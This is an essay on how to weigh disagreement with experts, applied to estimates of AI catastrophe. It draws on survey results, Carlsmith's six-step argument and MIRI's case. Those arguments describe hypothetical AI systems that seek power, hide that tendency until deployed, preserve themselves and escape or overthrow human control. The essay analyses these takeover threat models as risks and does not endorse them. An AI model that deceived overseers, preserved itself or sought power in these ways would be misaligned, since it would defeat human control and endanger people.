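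Pat also has to consider some reasons to doubt her judgment. Barnett thinks that a philosopher who learns that she overrates elegant theories should usually correct for this before deciding which theory to defend. If everyone took disagreement fully into account, they would all suspend judgment and nobody would explore the alternatives, but correcting for a personal bias doesn't have that effect.

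Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, reaches a similar position by dividing belief itself in two. He and his brother compete at estimating square roots in their heads, and each wins about half the time. When their answers differ, Everett suspends judgment. He also has an old friend who is about as good at philosophy as he is, but when they disagree about philosophy, he stands firm. He thinks he is rational both times, because he is following different principles:

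- *Probability*: believe whatever is most likely to be true on all your evidence, including other people's opinions.
- *Autonomy*: base your beliefs only on objective evidence and your own reasoning. Consider other people's arguments, but ignore the mere probability that they are right.

Everett calls beliefs of the first sort *perceptions* and those of the second sort *opinions*. The principle of probability suits people who have to act, which is why doctors ordinarily follow standards of care when lives are at stake. The principle of autonomy suits people who want to understand a subject or contribute to it. When peers disagree with him, Everett can perceive that he is probably wrong and still hold the opinion that he is right. He admits that it is odd to say someone both believes and doesn't believe the same thing, but he thinks his view is worth accepting despite this.

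In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher avoids that drawback. He agrees that inquiry benefits from researchers who are committed to their own theories, but he calls their commitment *endorsement* and distinguishes it from belief. Roughly, to endorse a theory is to commit to working as if it were true, for the good of the inquiry. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, he applies this to the problem that conciliationists should apparently doubt conciliationism. He argues that they can still endorse and defend it without being confident that it is true. *The rational inquirer* (2025) offers a related account, on which someone who discovers that a peer disagrees has a duty to double-check her conclusion but may keep it as a hypothesis.

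None of these accounts requires a dissenter to explain why the experts are wrong before she defends her view. Most require something closer to *Rebuttal*, since she has to consider the experts' arguments on their merits. The accounts also don't give her a reason to think her view is true, so being permitted to defend it doesn't entitle her to be confident of it.

### Is this kind of advocacy insincere?

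It can seem dishonest to argue for a claim while giving it a credence of 0.1. A competitive debater does this, but everyone knows that the organizers assigned her a side.

Barnett replies that sincerity doesn't require belief. Because of the drug, Basil no longer trusts her answer, but she can still explain in good faith why it seems right to her, and she can see no flaw in the explanation. If asked to argue for the opposite answer, she would have little to say and might feel that she was trying to trick her audience. By contrast, a juror who has seen an inadmissible video of the crime can set it aside and vote to acquit, but the defendant won't seem innocent to her.

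This shows that Basil isn't pretending, but not that her listeners will understand her correctly. *Endorsement and assertion* distinguishes between assertions in research that advocate a theory and those that add to a field's common stock of information. At a philosophy seminar, people know that someone who says "physicalism is true" is usually advocating a theory. A newspaper reader who sees a doctor say "drug Y works better" will probably take it as information and may ask for Y. The doctor can prevent this by adding that most of her colleagues disagree and that she prescribes X herself.

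The audience also affects how much good her advocacy does. In another of Barnett's examples, Gavin is an expert who favours a policy that most other experts think harmful. He has usually been wrong when in such a minority. Barnett thinks Gavin should still argue for the policy on a committee of experts, because they can find the flaw in his case if there is one. Members of the public often can't, so he has less reason to expect that they will be persuaded only if he is right.

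Everett gives a psychological reason for wanting advocates to believe what they say. He says that most philosophers are poor actors and that few people could endure years of ridicule for a theory they thought was probably false. This may well be true, but it is also a reason for caution, because if Holly has to feel convinced of Y to study it well, she may find it hard to keep prescribing X.

### Acting against the experts' advice

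Barnett thinks that if Gavin were a governor who could enact or veto the policy alone, he should veto it. So someone deciding for other people should normally act on her all-things-considered credence. But what she should do also depends on the stakes.

One argument in the forum debate over modesty is that departing from a consensus raises both the chance of being wrong and the value of being right. If a neglected idea is correct, few other people will already have used it. Suppose a dissenter thinks her project has a 0.6 chance of gaining $500,000, while experts give it a 0.1 chance of gaining $100,000. If she trusts both views equally, she should calculate the project's expected gain on each view and then average the two, which gives $155,000. Averaging the chances and the gains separately gives only 0.35 × $300,000, or $105,000, because it doesn't account for the chance and the gain both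 being higher if her view is right.

This corrects the arithmetic but doesn't entitle her to ignore the experts. Being unpopular also doesn't always make an idea more valuable if it is right. A new landing method that 99% of pilots reject may save a little fuel if it works and kill everyone on board if it doesn't.

The stakes can also justify precautions against something that probably won't happen. Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam has a hidden fault. Her colleagues disagree and advise against an inspection, so she lowers her credence in the fault to 0.05. If there is a fault, the dam will collapse and do $500 million of damage. A precaution is worth taking, on a simple reckoning, if

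$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where *p* is her credence in the fault, *L* is the loss, *r* is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, and *C* is its cost. If inspecting and repairing the dam would cost $1 million and would certainly prevent the collapse, it is worth doing at any credence above 0.002. She can therefore agree with her colleagues that the dam is probably sound and still have it inspected against their advice. People make the same kind of argument about advanced AI.

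She should first find out why the experts advise against an inspection. If they also put the chance of a fault at 5%, they may have treated a small risk as no risk. But they may know that inspections cost far more than she thinks or usually miss such faults. Their advice would then be evidence about *C* or *r*, and she should take it as seriously as their opinion about the dam.

### Costs on the other side, and very small probabilities

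An argument for one precaution doesn't justify every precaution. People who argue for a precaution often count only the disaster it might prevent. If draining the reservoir cost $60 million, it would not be worth doing to avoid an expected loss of $25 million. And if there were a 6% chance that draining it quickly would set off an equally destructive landslide, it would be safer to leave the water where it was.

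It also matters how many people can act alone. If any of twenty engineers could drain the reservoir without permission, the most worried one would in practice decide, and she has probably overestimated the risk. An engineer in that position has more reason to argue for draining it than to open the gates herself.

The reasoning becomes much less reliable when the probabilities are tiny. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If you object that this is extremely unlikely, he can always threaten more people. Philosophers haven't agreed on what is wrong with his argument, or on a probability below which a risk may be ignored. But nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and paying him might be just as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. A 5% chance doesn't raise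 these problems, and people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that.

Being able to explain the experts' error can make the difference between a dissenter's credence being 5% and being far lower. Suppose the engineer and her colleagues are as reliable as the reader and experts in the earlier calculation, and she also starts at 0.5. If three colleagues independently reject her claim, her credence falls to about 0.005, which still justifies the inspection. A fourth rejection lowers it to 0.0006, which is too low to justify it. But suppose she had reason from the start to give a probability of 0.3 to a distortion affecting the whole profession, such as pressure from the dam's owners, and that it would make each colleague reject a true claim 60% of the time instead of 10%, as in the earlier calculation. Her credence after four rejections would then be 0.19.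 The inspection would be worth the money many times over, and so would draining the reservoir, if that could be done safely.

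## What AI experts believe about catastrophe, and whether there is a consensus

An *AI catastrophe* here means human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. It is hard to tell which experts someone disagrees with by accepting or rejecting the case for such a catastrophe, because several groups could claim to be the experts and pollsters have used the word "catastrophe" for anything from extinction to a very expensive accident.

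### The surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

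One question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A reader who wants to defer to these researchers still has to choose a number. Averaging their credences, as Adam and Beatrice did over the oak, gives about 18%, which is higher than the median because a minority gave high estimates.

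A year earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the median later doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them switch. In the newer survey, 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%.

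The answers are rough in other ways too. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when every occupation could be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The two questions are close in meaning, and the researchers don't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

Nine out of ten people who got the invitation didn't reply. If researchers who would say 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 34% instead of 51%. Nobody knows whether this happened, but people interested in the subject can give very different answers from others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard, asked almost the same question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. The AI Impacts team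 also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a panel of AI experts since 2025. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2%. If by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10%. These estimates cover a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors in charge, but not a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

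It is less clear how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge which scenario had come true, and at first reported their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It revised the report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the experts' forecasts mostly fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. They also found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

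Estimates are much higher when less harm counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Answer |
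|---|---|---|---|
| Published machine-learning researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | No date | Median 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
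| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Experts can also give catastrophe a high probability without it being their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. These results are consistent with the 10% estimate, but some respondents may not treat it as they would a 10% chance of dying in an operation.

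### Have the sceptics assessed the argument?

A believer might reply that most machine-learning researchers have never studied the argument they reject. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people. He got 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academics and a tenth from AI safety researchers.

He asked how well respondents knew several concepts, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. This idea is a basic step in the usual argument for catastrophe. 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it.) For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at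 most heard of the concept. Even for the alignment problem itself, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests, 33% had at most heard of it.

Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

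His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of that correlation may exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. People can also have the idea without knowing the term. Just over half the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, though far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence".

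Field also had each participant read one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them clearly changed people's views. A few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for studying the arguments, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the texts would probably have changed views a little more. Some sceptics also gave reasons. One complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph, which is a real objection to some arguments about AI, even if that participant hadn't heard of instrumental convergence.

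Grundmann's case for letting an expert's judgment replace one's own depends on the expert having already considered one's evidence. Many machine-learning researchers apparently haven't considered the argument for catastrophe in any detail, so someone who accepts it can reasonably discount their rejection of it. But she must also discount higher estimates from researchers who don't know the argument, because a 10% estimate from one of them supports it no more than a 1% estimate does.

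Better-informed researchers also disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI abilities.

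### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people together to argue about such risks at length. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for experts on various threats to humanity and for *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the AI experts' median estimate was a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was about 2%. Individual estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction this century ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme tenth of answers.

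In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, while the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other in two months.

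The Institute looked for the cause of the disagreement and didn't find that either side had misunderstood the other or failed to engage. The groups expected fairly similar things by 2030, but they differed over the longer term and over how much weight to give history. The sceptics thought that big changes usually come slowly and that people adapt to them. The concerned group thought that history is a poor guide to what happens when something more intelligent than people exists.

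The earlier arithmetic shows why arguments would have so little effect on people who start this far apart. An argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%. The argument in the invented example had a ratio of 4, which would move her to about 0.5%. She could find it quite persuasive, and the other side could still think she had ignored it. By 2023 the participants had probably also heard most of the arguments and taken them into account.

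Over a longer period, the two groups agreed much more. Asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider range of harms that included major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics thought a disaster this century was very unlikely, but they didn't think AI was harmless.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved, and both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because forecasters could badly underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that people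 will keep control of it. The Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

### The range of public positions

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The same article reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

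Several current and former employees of the leading companies agree with Hinton or go further. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance at about 50%, with no time frame, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something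 to say were the most likely to accept.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is at the other end. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at 0%, though the 2023 post that Field cites gives less than 1%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject putting numbers on the risk. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is above zero. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that language models will lead to general intelligence, yet he wants governments to regulate AI strictly. Whether he counts as a sceptic or a believer depends on the question.

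### Who is an expert on which part

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines judgments from several fields. Machine-learning researchers know the most about what current methods can do, but most have no special training in predicting what methods will do in twenty years. Whether a very capable system would resist control is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one about goals and agency. Biologists and security specialists are better placed to judge whether such a system could kill everyone if it tried.

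Some of these specialists are unconvinced by the part of the argument that concerns their own field. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a working pathogen depends on getting the order, temperature and environment right, and would more likely fail than succeed (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in the command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. They said this could change if countries build AI into their decisions about using the weapons. They also thought AI might transform the design of pathogens. The argument is about systems far more capable than today's, and neither Xing's remark nor the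 RAND finding about nuclear weapons is much evidence about those.

Small disagreements about each step towards catastrophe compound into a large disagreement about its overall probability. Suppose catastrophe requires four things to happen, each conditional on the ones before. Someone who gives each a probability of 0.6 gets a 13% chance of catastrophe, and someone who gives each 0.3 gets 0.8%. Each person is an expert on at most one of the four and has to rely on other people or guesswork for the rest.

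AI safety researchers have studied the argument as a whole, so they have the best claim to be experts on it. But as Muehlhauser suspected years ago, many of them entered the field because they were already worried. Company researchers have seen the newest systems, but they also have commercial interests. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told CityNews that AI companies are tempted to make doomsday arguments because such arguments help with recruiting. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complains of the opposite bias. He says executives express fear in private and choose their words to sound sensible in the press.

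### What each side is dissenting from

As a group, AI researchers neither consider the risk of catastrophe negligible nor expect a catastrophe. About half of those who answered AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance at 10% or more, and about 74% put it below 25%. Researchers are closer to a consensus that the risk deserves work. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research.

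Someone who thinks catastrophe more likely than not therefore disagrees with at least three quarters of the published researchers who replied. That majority is close to the four-to-one ratio that Frances uses to define a minority view, and may well exceed it, because many of those who gave 25% or more presumably gave less than 50%. Someone who puts the risk below 1% disagrees with at least 51% of the researchers, but agrees with most of the superforecasters in the 2023 study. Someone who puts it at 10% disagrees with hardly any experts, though a group of experts who all agree on that figure would be hard to find.

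## The two views applied to arguments for AI catastrophe

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might think that very capable AI is far off, that people will find it easy to control, or that they would stop it in time if it misbehaved. Someone who puts the chance at 60% can find out where the two of them disagree only by splitting the argument into steps and comparing their views on each one.

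### Six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a leading version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, business strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand fairly accurately what they could do if they gained power over people. He then estimates the probability that each of six claims will be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are.

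| Claim | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Most relevant expertise | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Machine learning, computer hardware | Forecast from trends |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Economics, the AI industry | Forecast, partly observation |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | AI safety research | Partly experiment, mostly forecast |
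| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | AI safety research, regulation | Forecast |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Security, military strategy, biology, politics | Forecast without a precedent |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral philosophy | Value judgment |

Multiplying the six figures gives about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He raised his estimate to more than 10% in a May 2022 note.

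Only the multiplication resembles splitting a restaurant bill, in that anyone can check it and two people who do so carefully will agree. The figures are much harder to check. On the third claim, for example, Carlsmith thinks developers might remove most of the danger by training systems against every visible attempt to seek power, but also that a system might hide the tendency until it is in use. Researchers can test whether current systems hide it, but they have to guess whether the results will hold for much more capable ones.

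AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* takes a similar approach to a similar argument. It says that whether the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", because the answer depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from ours, and how easily it could do damage.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are very uncertain. When he tried low and high figures for each step, the overall probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also warns that splitting an argument into more steps tends to bias the estimate downward, because people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier claims are true and hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. Catastrophe could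 also happen even if one of his claims is false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives.

### The confident version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think catastrophe is far more likely. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in September 2025 the two published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion. Earlier that year they had argued for the same conclusion with four colleagues in MIRI's *The Problem*. "It" is *superintelligence*, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. The argument has four main steps:

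1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.
2. A superintelligent AI will pursue goals tenaciously, because nobody can complete long and complicated tasks without working around obstacles.
3. Its goals will be the wrong ones. Developers can reward behaviour, but they can't choose the goals that form inside a system or reliably inspect them. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat that now makes many of them ill.
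4. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, either to use the Earth's resources for something else or to stop people from interfering, for instance by building a rival AI.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon.

Carlsmith's estimate is not directly comparable, because it includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. If we treat his first two claims as certain and keep his other figures, the total rises to about 10%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about claims 3 to 5. If we also keep his 95% for the last claim, claims 3 to 5 would each need a probability of about 98% for the total to reach 90%.

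MIRI would object to setting the problem up this way, because it thinks that many different paths lead to extinction and that survival requires everything to go right. The choice between these descriptions can matter more than any of the evidence. If six things each have a probability of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six, but 98.4% if survival does. People who disagree about the risk should ask which description fits the world better before they argue about any single step.

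A Lawfare review lists three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question explains much of the gap. Carlsmith expects AI to cause smaller disasters first, and thinks people might respond with recalls, new laws or even bans, as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. MIRI replies that a weak system's behaviour is little evidence of how a superintelligent one would behave, because only the superintelligent one would have a real chance to take over. Giving someone power in a board game while he knows you are watching doesn't show whether he would abuse real power.

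### If the premises are good

Suppose a reader has studied both versions and the main objections to them, and correctly judges that the evidence supports a 60% chance of catastrophe. On Kelly's early right-reasons view, she may stay at 60% no matter how many researchers say 5%, because their opinion doesn't make it any easier to give an AI the right goals.

The view justifies a sceptic in the same way if the evidence really supports 1%, but only one of the two can have read the evidence correctly. The view also justifies only as much confidence as the premises support. A reader who gives each of Carlsmith's six claims a probability of 0.8 should put the conclusion at only 26%, which is easy to miss when she finds every step convincing.

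She may also have no definite view of what the arguments support. Carlsmith spent months on the question and still found that his estimate could change tenfold with his mood. Kelly's later, total evidence view suits this situation better, because the less sure she is of what the arguments support, the more of her evidence comes from other people's opinions.

### A quarrel about dates

Yudkowsky took a steadfast position in a disagreement with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became known for predicting that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2027. By Yudkowsky's account, Aschenbrenner asked him when they first met why he expected AGI so soon, when people Aschenbrenner respected, many of them at Open Philanthropy, expected it around 2050. Aschenbrenner asked why Yudkowsky wasn't moving his estimate towards theirs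 at all, and told him he was no longer even pretending to be rational. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't consider those people his epistemic peers, and Aschenbrenner looked at him with contempt and walked away.

This is one man's memory of a conversation, and the other might remember it differently. Yudkowsky later wrote a longer version in which he gives his reasons, but stressed that nobody had actually spoken those lines. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks he was either present or heard about the exchange soon afterwards. He interprets it as a demand for the kind of respect towards senior effective altruists that a subject owes a king.

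Even if Yudkowsky was right that they weren't his peers, that doesn't mean he should have ignored them. Suppose he answers 90% of yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly, and three less reliable people each answer 70% correctly. If their errors are independent and all three disagree with him, the chance that he is right is only 41%.

He could answer that the experts weren't independent. He accuses Open Philanthropy of groupthink, and says people there dismissed anyone who wouldn't defer to the forecasters they respected. Some of them have told him that they did allow dissent. If he is right, their many forecasts might count as only one or two independent forecasts, and he could partly explain the experts' error. An outsider could test this by comparing staff members' forecasts from before and after they joined.

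In August 2021, Aschenbrenner gave only a 25% chance of AGI-level systems by 2070. He and many other forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, which is evidence that Yudkowsky is good at forecasting when AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. An early arrival bears most directly on Carlsmith's first claim, and raising that claim's probability from 65% to 100% raises his overall probability of catastrophe only from 5% to 8%. Researchers would also have less time to learn how to control AGI if it came early, which could make the third claim more likely, but Yudkowsky would need a separate argument to show by how much.

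### Yudkowsky's record

In his longer version of the conversation, Yudkowsky claims to be a better forecaster than the people he declined to follow. That is a claim to *Standing*, and others can check it against his record without taking a side on AI. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, looked at that record after Yudkowsky began writing as if extinction were nearly certain.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) lists several predictions by Yudkowsky that turned out badly. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making the breakthrough in a basement with little computing power. Progress since then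 has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel admits that he picked the bad examples and that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would look better. He concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is intelligent and has studied the subject for a long time. He later admitted that he should have dropped this claim or defended it more explicitly. He still put the risk of AI catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and thought it might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

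Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people with fewer mistakes on their records had mostly never made a bold claim, and that a mixed record is unavoidable for someone who breaks new ground. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook a good deal of weight. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker's credences may not deserve unusual weight. That seems right, since the first person to notice a danger may still misjudge how large it is.

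The probability of AI catastrophe affects decisions about which other risks to work on. Another commenter pointed out that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent other causes of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, can make a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, such work keeps half its value.

Conciliationists can accept Garfinkel's method, because Yudkowsky's failed predictions about nanotechnology, which Garfinkel cites, don't depend on the current argument about AI. But those failures count against Yudkowsky's authority, not his argument. A reader who found the argument convincing without knowing who wrote it has little reason to become less confident when she learns of them. The same test applies to Yudkowsky's opponents. Garfinkel notes that in 2008 Hanson praised Cyc, a long-running AI project that now looks like a dead end.

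### Why this is not Careful Checking

A reader of Carlsmith or MIRI has no method as reliable as the diner's repeated checks of the bill in Careful Checking. If she judges each of six claims soundly 90% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will judge all six soundly only about 53% of the time.

Rechecking the argument won't help her as much as rechecking a sum would, because she will bring the same intuitions to it. Carlsmith tried a different method, condensing his argument into three steps, and again got about 5%. But he had grown used to his original figures and didn't think the exercise did much to remove bias. Having several people estimate the steps independently would be a better check.

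If well-informed people disagree with someone who believes an argument for AI catastrophe, and she can't say why, she has to take seriously the possibility that she has misjudged a step. How far she should move toward their view depends on how much independent reason she has to trust their judgment. Machine-learning researchers have no record of predicting what a new technology will do to humanity, and the superforecasters' good record covers only short-term questions. Under Christensen's milder rule, she would therefore move toward their figure without simply adopting it. The weakness of the experts' record doesn't justify ignoring them completely, because her own record on such questions is usually no better.

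### 60% and 5%

Suppose, for illustration, that her own impression is 60% and a group of experts gives 5%. If she trusts the experts' judgment as much as her own, she can average the two and get 32.5%.

She could instead average the *log odds*, the logarithms of the odds. This comes to the same thing as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}}\approx 0.28$$

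Odds of 0.28 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 22%. The result is lower because 5% is the more extreme of the two opinions. It means odds of 19 to 1 against catastrophe, while 60% means odds of only 3 to 2 in favour.

If she thinks the experts are more reliable than she is, she can give them more weight.

| Weight on the experts | Averaging the credences | Averaging the log odds |
|---|---|---|
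| One half | 32.5% | 22% |
| Three quarters | 19% | 11% |
| Nine tenths | 10.5% | 7% |
| All of it | 5% | 5% |

In every row she concludes that catastrophe will probably not happen. She should stop telling people that it probably will, although she may still report 60% as her own impression. But none of these figures is negligible, and even 5% was more than enough to justify inspecting the dam.

The choice of method matters much more when she disagrees with someone who is almost certain. If the other person's credence is 0.1% instead of 5% and she gives both equal weight, averaging the credences yields 30%, while averaging the log odds yields about 4%. Averaging the credences can never take her below 30%, even if the other person has excellent grounds for being nearly certain. But if she averages log odds, someone who puts the chance at one in a million would lower her credence to about 0.1%,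 even if he made the number up. She can't choose sensibly between the methods without asking why he is so sure.

### Sceptics are dissenters too

The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who starts at 0.1% and gives equal weight to experts who say 5%. He ends at about 2.6% if he averages the credences, or 0.7% if he averages the log odds. Either way, his credence rises at least sevenfold.

A skeptic who calls the argument science fiction without saying which step he doubts also disagrees with many informed people. About half the researchers in the latest large survey gave catastrophe a chance of at least 10%. If believers have to explain why so many experts are less worried than they are, the skeptic also has to explain why so many are more worried than he is.

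He doesn't have to show that any premise is false, since moderate doubts about each step compound. But he should be able to say roughly where his doubts lie, because it takes a lot of doubt to reach a very low probability. If he halved Carlsmith's original probability for each of the first five claims, his estimate would still be 0.16%.

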